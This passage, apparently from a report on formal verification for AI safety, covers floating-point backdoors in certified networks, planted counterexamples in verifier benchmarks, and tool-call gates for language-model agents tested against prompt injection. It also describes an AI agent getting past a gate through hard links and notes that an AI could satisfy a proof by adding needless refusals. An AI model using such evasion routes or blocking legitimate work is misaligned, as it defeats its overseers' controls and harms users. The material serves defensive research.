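The researchers started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer adds numbers. One neuron adds 512 copies of 1/256, then adds a huge number ω and subtracts it again, which gives 2. If the computer starts with ω instead, each 1/256 is too small to change it, and the result is 0. The researchers connected the neuron so that a result of 2 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and a result of 0 makes it give wrong labels. Exact arithmetic always gives 2, so it never triggers the wrong labels.

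When a trigger was active, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. The researchers tried the order-based triggers in eight settings with different software, processors and batch sizes. They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each.

| What activates the backdoor | Settings that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
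|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | The precision it was designed for | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such neurons, so these results don't mean that certified networks commonly fail this way. The trigger that was hardest to detect also never fired in the settings tested. These results matter when the network comes from an untrusted producer, the situation proof-carrying code is meant for.

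Running the network on the target machine would immediately expose an active backdoor, because accuracy would be only 0.11 per cent. But the test has to match the way people will use the network. On one graphics processor, the easiest trigger activated the backdoor when the network received images one at a time but not in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires a machine that adds numbers in a fixed order, but parallel processors often change the order from run to run. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that handles this variation, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, which lets designers limit the rounding error in advance.

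### Planted counterexamples

Network verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because the right answer is often unknown. If only one tool certifies a network and nobody finds a counterexample, the tool may be better than its rivals or it may be wrong. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou certified every instance of one benchmark, but the organisers later found that these results were unsound.

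Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training networks to contain known counterexamples. They trained each network to mislabel chosen inputs within the permitted distance of ordinary examples, but to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a search would be unlikely to find the planted errors. They kept only counterexamples that survived several strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. The benchmark also includes ordinary examples, so that a verifier that certifies nothing can't pass.

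Any certificate for one of the 206 is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each issued up to 10 false certificates, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou issued 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued none, but neither could handle the two networks that accounted for 19 of the 2023 version's 29.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a library that the two tools use to calculate bounds. The library mishandled a type of layer that averages small blocks of an image. It treated each block as starting where the previous one ended, so when blocks overlapped, it produced wrong bounds without warning. Agreement between the two verifiers was therefore weak evidence that they were right, as with the Lean checkers that shared the Collatz bug. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers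 suspected a problem in how it used an external optimiser, but nobody had established the cause.

Some of the benchmark's creators also develop α,β-CROWN, so they had no obvious motive to make that tool look bad. The planted counterexamples also show that an unsuccessful attack proves little. In the two networks that the researchers examined more closely, the misclassified inputs were within about 0.001 of correctly classified ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, so an attacker searching nearby could easily miss them.

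The α,β-CROWN team also entered a small version in the following year's contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every instance in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that claims to have verified one probably has a bug. Because the report makes this public, a developer who reuses the set now could pass by never certifying anything in it.

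### Wrong results in the 2026 competition

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran thirteen tools on the same problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, so one mistake cancelled fifteen successes. These are some of the results from the main track:

| Tool | Place | Correct answers | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
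| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

Agate was an early version that its developer described as unfinished. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are more worrying because it is an established tool and came fourth despite them.

The last column counts both false certificates and cases in which a tool claimed to have a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one. The second kind of error cannot make an unsafe network look safe. The column also undercounts false certificates. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if it came with a valid counterexample, so a false certificate that no other tool refuted earned 10 points.

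The same uncertainty applies to Vibecheck, which its developers call "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote its code. Its second place shows that AI-written verifiers can compete with tools that specialists have refined for years. A clean record on these problems is some evidence that it is sound, but α,β-CROWN had also performed well in competitions before Zhou and colleagues found its bug.

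Rounding complicates even the counterexamples. In earlier years the organisers allowed a counterexample to miss the requirements by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property and another could submit a valid counterexample to it under the rules. In 2026, the input had to meet its requirements exactly, and the organisers ran the network themselves to check the output. If the output missed its requirements by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result did not count against tools that had certified the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that their run uses floating-point arithmetic, so its output may differ from that of the exact network that many verifiers analyse.

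Their long-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every certificate, like those some SMT solvers already provide. Such proofs would catch an error like the one in the shared library, because a separate checker would have to accept each bound. They would catch Szász and colleagues' backdoors only if they described the deployed arithmetic.

### From small networks to large agents

Size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. One competition benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. The difficulty depends on the type of network, the size of the input region and the property to be proved. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are still hard to verify. A benchmark for them contains two networks with only two or three layers, and its problems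 allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

Those two transformers classify about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. A robustness certificate shows that a small change to an image won't alter the label, but the label can still be wrong.

The networks in *SoundnessBench* have between 10 and 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues chose small networks because verifiers often reach no verdict on large ones, which would hide the verifiers' bugs. For the simplest image networks in the set, every verifier certified fewer than half of the ordinary examples within 100 seconds. A false certificate on a small network is a good reason to distrust the same verifier on a large one, but a correct certificate is much weaker evidence that the verifier will work there, because a larger network may use layers that the benchmark didn't test, or the verifier may run out of time.

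It is also hard to specify what safety means for a large language-model agent, and faster verifiers wouldn't solve that problem. For an image classifier, a researcher can define a region around one picture and require the label to stay the same within it. Nobody knows how to describe in the same way all the emails an agent might receive, or which replies to them would be harmful.

Results on shields transfer more easily because the proof doesn't depend on the size of the network. Shields still require someone to recognise a dangerous action before it happens, which is simple when a drone is near a boundary but much harder when an agent gives bad advice.

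Controllers are usually tested in simulated surroundings. One competition benchmark asks verifiers to prove that a controller keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, stable. A second small neural network simulates the quadrotor's motion. It was trained to approximate the equations of flight so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. The certificate therefore covers only the approximation. Extending it to the original equations would require proving how far the two can differ, and a real quadrotor also differs from the equations.

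A second benchmark uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A generator network produces the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The verifier can consider every image that the generator can produce within the stated limits. The certificate doesn't cover conditions that the generator can't reproduce, which might include a wet taxiway at dusk.

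These tests can show that a verifier finds proofs, how long it takes and whether it makes mistakes. Showing that the simulated plant behaves like the real one requires measurements of the real system, which for a large agent may include other people and organisations.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

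In the small drone example, the equation d′ = d − u is the world model, the requirement that d never become negative is the specification, and the table of intervals is the verifier's evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable evidence for AI systems that run critical infrastructure or act with great autonomy. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate safety before using them, as engineers already must in other safety-critical industries.

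The framework states its world model explicitly, which is an advantage over methods that don't. But a wrong world model can make the certificate irrelevant even if every calculation in it is correct. For example, a steady wind might blow the drone half a metre towards the zone each second. The certified controller never flies away from the zone, because u cannot be negative. Starting from 10 metres, the drone is 5.5 metres away after one second and 3.25 after two, and it enters the zone on the eighth step.

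### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed case against the proposal. Dickson also criticises a related paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue for machines with provable safety properties, such as DNA synthesisers that cannot make dangerous organisms.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof covered the program's internal logic, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

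He then argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting how a new virus would affect people, he says, would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require measurements to start from. Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

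Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will help build the models. Dickson accepts that AI can find proofs but sees little sign that it will soon produce complete models of physics or biology. If only a superintelligent system could build them, the method would come too late to make such a system safe.

Dickson's final objection is that even if a DNA synthesiser comes with a flawless proof, the buyer still has to establish that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defect and no backdoor. This is the physical counterpart of Szász and colleagues' attack, but it is harder to fix because the buyer has no equivalent of recomputing the formula from the program. Users of a chatbot that runs on someone else's computers cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that physical guarantees would require continuous, intrusive inspections,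 which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, so proving a molecule harmless is far beyond current knowledge.

### How accurate the world model has to be

Dickson describes the proposal's supporters as seeking a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers in a comment that the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. This goal is more realistic, but the probability also comes from the world model. If the model assigns a strong gust a one-in-a-million probability and such gusts occur every winter, the certified limit is wrong.

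Another reader objects that Dickson attacks a harder problem than the one supporters of verification want to solve. A synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs a list of sequences and a way to compare them, not a simulation of the human body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but it doesn't help with new ones, the case Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds emphasise.

The replies also point to a weakness in Dickson's argument about simulation. A sound model only has to include everything that might happen, so an engineer protecting the drone needs an upper limit on the wind, not a weather forecast. If the wind w can be from 0 to half a metre per second, the model becomes d′ = d − u − w, and a verifier would correctly reject the controller. A new controller that could fly away from the zone at half a metre per second could pass.

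Such a model may include too much. If the engineer allows for wind of any strength, no controller can pass. For a synthesiser, the model "any unfamiliar sequence might be harmful" is sound, but it would forbid most new research. A model is useful when people know a limit that holds in practice and still leaves room to act, as engineers do for brakes, voltages and wind loads.

Nobody in this debate has given a sound model of human behaviour. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme described below, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter there asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. The question is fair, because if the model allowed people to do anything in response to any message, no message could be certified as safe.

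A second critic, also commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and useful. The same critic supports monitoring systems as they run, but argues that this would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check one of its conditions. If the drone chooses a move of 0 and its distance still shrinks from 2 metres to 1.5, the world model must be wrong. The monitor would detect this four seconds before the drone entered the zone. It would not help if the first unexpected event caused the harm.

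Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the axioms, so it does not show, as some supporters claim, that every safety property that holds must have a proof. Pérez-Acle's program q, for example, is safe, but the theory behind its verifier cannot prove that it is. For a physical system, the axioms include the world model, and no theorem can supply a fact about the world that the model leaves out.

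### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, who designed the programme and was its first director, hoped this would help build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

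In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled part of the Safeguarded AI programme, which had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for building models and proofs. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

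Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Her May 2026 plan moves the £18 million intended for specialised AI into software tools for modelling and proof. She writes that timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with power grids, medical devices and other physical systems to follow as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027. A further funding round was to support a small number of projects, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists it as open from 4 September to 31 October 2026.

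ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and software offers faster feedback. In giving these reasons, ARIA doesn't concede that physical world models are infeasible, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson. Success in cybersecurity wouldn't settle it either. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration is a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. Its world model has to describe data packets, software and processors, which people designed and documented, whereas nobody designed a virus's effect on the body.

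The new focus is also the part of the proposal that its critics already accept. Dickson expects verified code to become more important as AI systems run more infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it replaces work on making the AI systems themselves safe.

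## Trials of verified rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

Tool-call gates work like the drone's shield, but they check a language-model agent's calls to tools, such as a program that sends payments. Any proof covers the rules and the gate, not the language model.

Most organisations already have rules for their staff, but in ordinary language. In the usual design, a language model translates the written policy into formal rules and a program analyses them for defects. The gate then applies the rules to every call without consulting a language model. For example, a bank's policy on payments might become:

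```
refuse send_money(recipient, amount)
    unless recipient is named by the customer
        or recipient is in the account's payment history
```

Several groups built and tested such gates in 2026, but they used "verified" to mean different things. Some checked only that each rule could work, while others proved that no sequence of allowed actions could cause a stated harm.

### Rules that could never work

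Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that turns a written policy into a gate in four passes:

1. The first pass splits the policy into clauses.
2. The second asks a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, and a later vote drops candidates that only a minority of the attempts produced.
3. The third compares every candidate with the list of available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
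4. The fourth writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

They tried this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. The model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. The third pass found defects in 29 of the airline candidates (37 per cent), rejecting 24 and repairing 5, and in 7 of the shop candidates (13 per cent), rejecting 2 and repairing 5. After the vote and removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

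The shop's policy requires staff to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. The third pass fixed the rule by exempting those two tools.

A larger commercial model made a worse version of this mistake for the airline, which has no authentication tool. Its rule blocked all 14 airline tools until an event that could never happen. The gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a set of rules, and it dropped this rule. Both rules sound reasonable in English, and a reader would have to compare them with the list of tools to notice the problem.

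Yu and colleagues measured what the checks contribute by switching them all off on a separate set of candidates. In the resulting rule sets, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function. The checks simply compare names, without a solver or proof assistant. They establish that each rule can work, but not that it matches the policy.

### Violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues counted violations by applying a separate, handwritten set of rules to every executed call that could change data. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model.

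| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that could change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Part of this improvement depends on how one reads the policy. Many violations occurred when a customer said "yes" once and the agent then made several changes. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has announced, the violation rates without a gate fall to 36.8 and 13.6 per cent, and the gate still lowers both. Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the airline improvement is significant when the agent must succeed at the same task two, three or four times.

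With the gate, a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, raised its success rate on the airline tasks from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent, even though the number of calls it executed that could change data fell from 413 to 28. It succeeded in 117 of 250 runs, and at most 28 of those included such a call, so the agent changed nothing in at least 89 successful runs. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so leaving the bookings alone must have been the right outcome in those runs, for example because the customer wanted something the policy forbids.

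A gate that refused every change would probably have passed those 89 runs too. They make up 35.6 per cent of the total, well above the 22.8 per cent that the agent passed with no gate. A rise in completed tasks is therefore weak evidence that a gate allows useful work, unless the benchmark contains enough tasks that require a change.

The drawback is easier to see in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each of its four settings.

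| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email and files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule allows the agent to act only on targets the user has named. This works well for payments, because customers usually say whom they want to pay. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted. The user hasn't named the link, and the gate cannot distinguish it from one an attacker planted, so it blocks both.

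With an earlier version of the Slack rules, the agent completed 57.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, but only because some rules blocked nothing. They checked for an argument called `recipient` in tools that had no such argument, and allowed the call when it was missing. Attackers succeeded in 15 of 105 attempts under these rules. Correcting the rules to check the right arguments stopped all 15 attacks, but reduced the ordinary tasks completed to 14.3 per cent.

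### Proofs about sequences of actions

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm that takes several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to read a confidential inventory and to upload a harmless status report. If the agent overwrites the report with the inventory and then uploads the report, the upload command is unchanged but now leaks the inventory.

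Tether deals with this by labeling every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order of confidentiality. A copy takes its label from the original. The gate allows the first upload because the report is Public, and refuses the second because the intervening copy operation has made the report Sensitive. This works no matter how many intermediate files the agent uses.

The gate also keeps a label t for the agent itself, which is the highest label of anything it has read. One of the rules refuses to let the agent read a file labelled Secret, and another does the same for data from the network. From these rules it follows that t never becomes Secret:

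1. At the start, t is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
2. Suppose this is still true after some number of proposed actions. If the gate refuses the next one, t doesn't change.
3. If the gate allows the agent to read something, its label is at most Sensitive. The new t is the higher of that label and the old t, so it is also at most Sensitive.
4. No other kind of action changes t.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties in Lean for a policy of 24 rules, with a language model writing the proofs. One property is that Secret data never leaves the local network. Another is that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. By induction, the properties hold for sequences of tool calls of any length. They also hold from any starting set of labels, so nobody has to repeat the proofs for each task.

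Tether checks shell commands, which can do almost anything. A command's effects can't be determined from its text, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network requests, and records the command's calls to the operating system. It translates that record into 11 types of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

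Sistla and colleagues tested the gate on recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, including some in which the agent also pursued a harmful goal. They compared the gate with Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
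| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs in which Tether can trace every action. It leaves out runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as planting a fault in code the agent has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that in 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other, understanding the agent's behaviour required reading the content, so no gate of this kind could judge those runs.

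The trial also used recorded runs, so it did not measure task completion. After a refusal, a live agent might have found another way to finish the task or to attack. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and a person might have wanted to stop some of those. Another 17 involved confidential files, which an agent can open by accident when it searches a whole disk for a word.

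### A gate that refuses everything

Suppose a bank wants proof that its agent never transfers more than the balance, never pays a recipient the customer hasn't named, and never changes a password without the customer's confirmation. Here is a gate that satisfies all three properties:

```
gate(action, facts):
    return "refuse"
```

The proof is again by induction. Before the first proposal, the agent has done none of these things. If it has done none of them after n proposals, the gate refuses the next one, so it has still done none of them. Lean would accept this proof, and it isn't vacuous in the sense of having contradictory premises. The properties are sensible, and the gate has them. But the gate also blocks legitimate payments, such as when a customer with a balance of 100 asks the agent to pay 30 to a named landlord.

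The same gate satisfies any property stating that the agent never performs some action, and also all seven of Tether's properties. Making a gate stricter can never break a proof of this kind, because any sequence of actions that the stricter gate allows was already possible under the looser one. An AI system told to revise a set of rules until the proof succeeds could therefore always make it succeed by adding refusals.

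Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules created at Amazon Web Services. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. One language model wrote the rules, Cedar's own tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether the rules matched the policy.

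The researchers then applied the rules to recorded runs of MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-records tasks. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent with an ordinary task tried to change a record, and all 99 runs in which an agent given a manipulative prompt tried to do so. Mondl and colleagues count a higher rate of blocking as better because their rules cover more of the policy than an earlier hand-written set, but a gate that refused every change would get a perfect score on this measure.

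The rules may be less restrictive than these figures suggest. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it changes a record. The recorded agents ran without a gate to prompt them to do this, and a live agent might have complied after the first refusal. But the trial didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish, so it doesn't show whether the gate is too strict to be useful.

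### Evidence that needed actions are allowed

A certificate for a gate therefore needs a second part, which shows that the gate allows the actions people need. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build this into the specification. Before a model writes any Cedar policy, they fix two kinds of limit. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not go beyond. If F is the floor, C the ceiling and P the set of requests that the policy allows, the verifier checks that

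> F ⊆ P ⊆ C.

A policy that refuses everything has an empty P, so it fails if F contains any request. Pérez-Acle draws the same kind of distinction between programs a verifier must admit and programs it may admit.

In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. Members of her band and the producer may download any track that isn't under embargo. The floor is the set of all these downloads. The ceiling is the same set, because under the instructions anything not described is denied. If a policy fails either check, Cedar's analyser supplies a request that the policy wrongly allows or denies, and the model uses that request to repair the policy.

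The system, AutoCedar, found a policy that met the limits for each of the 221 tasks in a benchmark by the same researchers. On 200 tasks with an independently prepared correct policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89 per cent), compared with 132 (66 per cent) when the same model wrote policies directly. The tests ran no agent, so they don't measure completed tasks either.

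The floor and the ceiling come from the same small statements, which a person or a language model approves one at a time, so a mistake in one statement can affect both. For example, if the statement about band members refers only to users whose role is "band member", members of any band could download the album. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that no later check would reveal the mistake.

Each floor also covers only a single request, while most tasks take several steps. Suppose a bank's agent may look up a recipient only after the customer has approved the payment, and may ask for approval only after it has looked up the recipient. Each action is allowed in some state, but the agent can never reach either state. Yu and colleagues concede that their system would accept such a pair of rules, because it checks each rule separately.

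To rule this out, someone has to produce a complete sequence of allowed actions from the start of a task to its end. The sequence is finite, so anyone can check it by running it through the gate. NOMOS does something similar with recordings of an agent that worked without a gate. For each rule and tool, it counts how often the rule would have refused a call in a successful run.

A trial with a telephone company's policy exposed a rule with its meaning reversed. The policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule had passed every structural check, yet it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. It also would not have stopped a request for a bill that wasn't overdue.

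### What the proof takes for granted

Even a gate with both kinds of evidence protects the bank only if conditions outside its stated properties also hold. Four of these conditions apply to almost every tool-call gate.

| Hidden assumption | How it could fail at a bank | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | The agent writes a script that contacts the payment server directly | Tether |
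| The facts the gate reads are true | A fraudster sends the customer a small payment and so appears in the payment history | NOMOS, in part |
| Tools do what their descriptions say | A tool that "checks the balance" also extends the overdraft | Tether, for shell commands |
| The rules match the written policy | The rule on confirmation omits changes of address | NOMOS and AutoCedar |

Tether tests the first assumption most directly, because its gate observes what a command does to files and the network, including commands hidden in scripts. Sistla and colleagues asked another AI agent to get past the gate on ten tasks, five that involved stealing a file and five that involved changing a protected one. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time against the first version. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Two rounds of repairs reduced the rate to zero, but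 this figure doesn't cover methods outside Tether's scope, because a language model discarded any attempt that used them.

A tool-call gate doesn't check the text of an agent's replies. In NOMOS's travel trial, four of the five successful attacks only required the agent to recommend something in its reply.

NOMOS partly tests whether the facts are true. Its gate takes facts only from the user's messages and the results of tools, and ignores anything the agent claims. Yu and colleagues tried 144 banking attacks in which the planted text also claimed that the customer had approved the payment. None got the agent to pay the attacker. In 7 of them, the agent made a payment the customer hadn't asked for to someone in the customer's payment history, which the rule permits. They could not test the fraudster's trick in the table, because AgentDojo's attackers cannot add transactions to the history.

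The gate can also base a wrong decision on a true fact. In one run, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the user's message contained a "1" that numbered an item in a list.

A missing fact can be as dangerous as a false one. In Mondl and colleagues' policy, the rule on restating the patient's identity applies only if a record of the session is available, and a base rule permits everything that no other rule forbids. If the record were missing, the identity rule would not stop the agent from changing a patient's data. Mondl and colleagues did not test how accurately their software extracts such facts from a conversation.

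For the third assumption, Tether relies on its own translation of system calls into abstract actions rather than on descriptions of commands. The Lean proofs cover only what happens after that translation. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating chains of file operations for which they knew the correct abstract actions. A program carried out each chain by randomly chosen methods, such as ordinary copying, pipes between programs or direct transfers inside the operating system. They then checked that the gate reached the right decision and fixed the faults they found. The other systems assume that each tool behaves as described.

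Audits of code specifications also examine the fourth assumption, and the results here are similar. NOMOS's gate left 40 violations in the shop trial. Of these, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never turned into rules, and 9 were changes of address that the confirmation rule didn't cover.

Mistakes in the other direction, where a rule refuses a call that the policy allows, are harder to find. The airline's policy lets passengers with basic economy tickets change to a better cabin, but NOMOS's rule refused any change to their flights or cabin. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used as an independent check contained the same mistake. In one comparison, the hand-written rules also refused all 228 airline calls that NOMOS's rules refused, including those refused by mistake. The researchers found the cause after a language-model judge disputed some of the refusals. But in an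 earlier audit, the judge had been wrong about the facts in 30 of the 77 cases where it disagreed with the hand-written rules.

### Tasks that nobody tried

Tether stopped all 344 attacks in its trial, but those attacks aren't a random sample of future attacks. In the benchmark that supplied 199 of them, the agent pursued only four different harmful goals, and a real attacker would also look for the cases the benchmark omits. If the attacks were a random sample, the result would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.9 per cent, because a higher rate would produce no failures in 344 attempts less than 5 per cent of the time.

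The rate of false alarms, 4.7 per cent in this evaluation, could well be higher on tasks that played no part in setting up the policy. Sistla and colleagues revised the policy repeatedly with the help of a language model, and evaluated each version on benchmark runs to find rules that needed improvement. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description.

Tether's seven properties are less exposed to this problem because they hold for any sequence of abstract actions, including those in tasks nobody has thought of, as long as the labels are right and the translation is accurate. There is no comparable guarantee that a gate will allow useful actions. How often it refuses legitimate work depends on the work, and the trials measured this only for the tasks they included. With NOMOS, the share of tasks completed fell by about 8 percentage points in banking and 76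 on Slack, so the banking figures alone would not have predicted the loss on Slack.

Rules may not handle new tools correctly. Suppose the bank gives its agent a loan-opening tool that the written policy doesn't mention. NOMOS's rules apply only to the tools they list, so its gate would let every loan through until someone updated the rules. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so a policy without a general permission would block the loans, including those that customers wanted. Tether's rules concern files, privileges and network addresses, so they would apply to a new program at once, but they could not determine whether a customer should have a loan.

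Operators can learn more from their own traffic than from a benchmark by running the gate without enforcing it, recording what it would have refused, and correcting the rules before anyone depends on them. Once the gate is active, they can send refused actions to a person instead of blocking them, as Sistla and colleagues suggest for some of Tether's refusals. That person can approve actions needed for legitimate tasks that the rules didn't anticipate, but won't see harmful actions that the rules allow.

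## Faults found in verified software and in verifiers in use

Running a gate, or any other verified program, in real use can expose faults that its proof doesn't cover. Researchers have tested finished programs that came with proofs and traced the faults to their causes. These studies began before AI systems wrote proofs, and the newest examine software that AI agents wrote or verified in 2026.

### An attack on lean-zip

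De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes lean-zip, an AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib. The main theorem proved about lean-zip is that decompression recovers the original data, at any compression level, for data under about a gigabyte.

In April 2026, a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend and described the results in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with detectors for invalid memory access. It also crafted 48 files to imitate known attacks on zlib.

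In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. It found two other faults, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one if it listed an enormous size for its contents.

The first fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The malicious file gave its size as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold. Adding 24 to this number wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then let the program read much more data into that space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault.

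The second fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The reader requested as much memory as the file specified, without checking that amount against the file's actual size, and the program crashed when memory ran out. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the amount first.

The round-trip theorem only partly explains the clean result. Lean normally requires programmers to prove that an array index is in bounds or check it at run time, which prevents many memory faults even in programs with no other proofs. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any file. The fuzzers looked for crashes and invalid memory access, so they could have missed a decompressor bug that only produced wrong output. For files that other programs compressed, the main evidence of correct output is that lean-zip passed zlib's existing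 test suite.

### CompCert and Csmith

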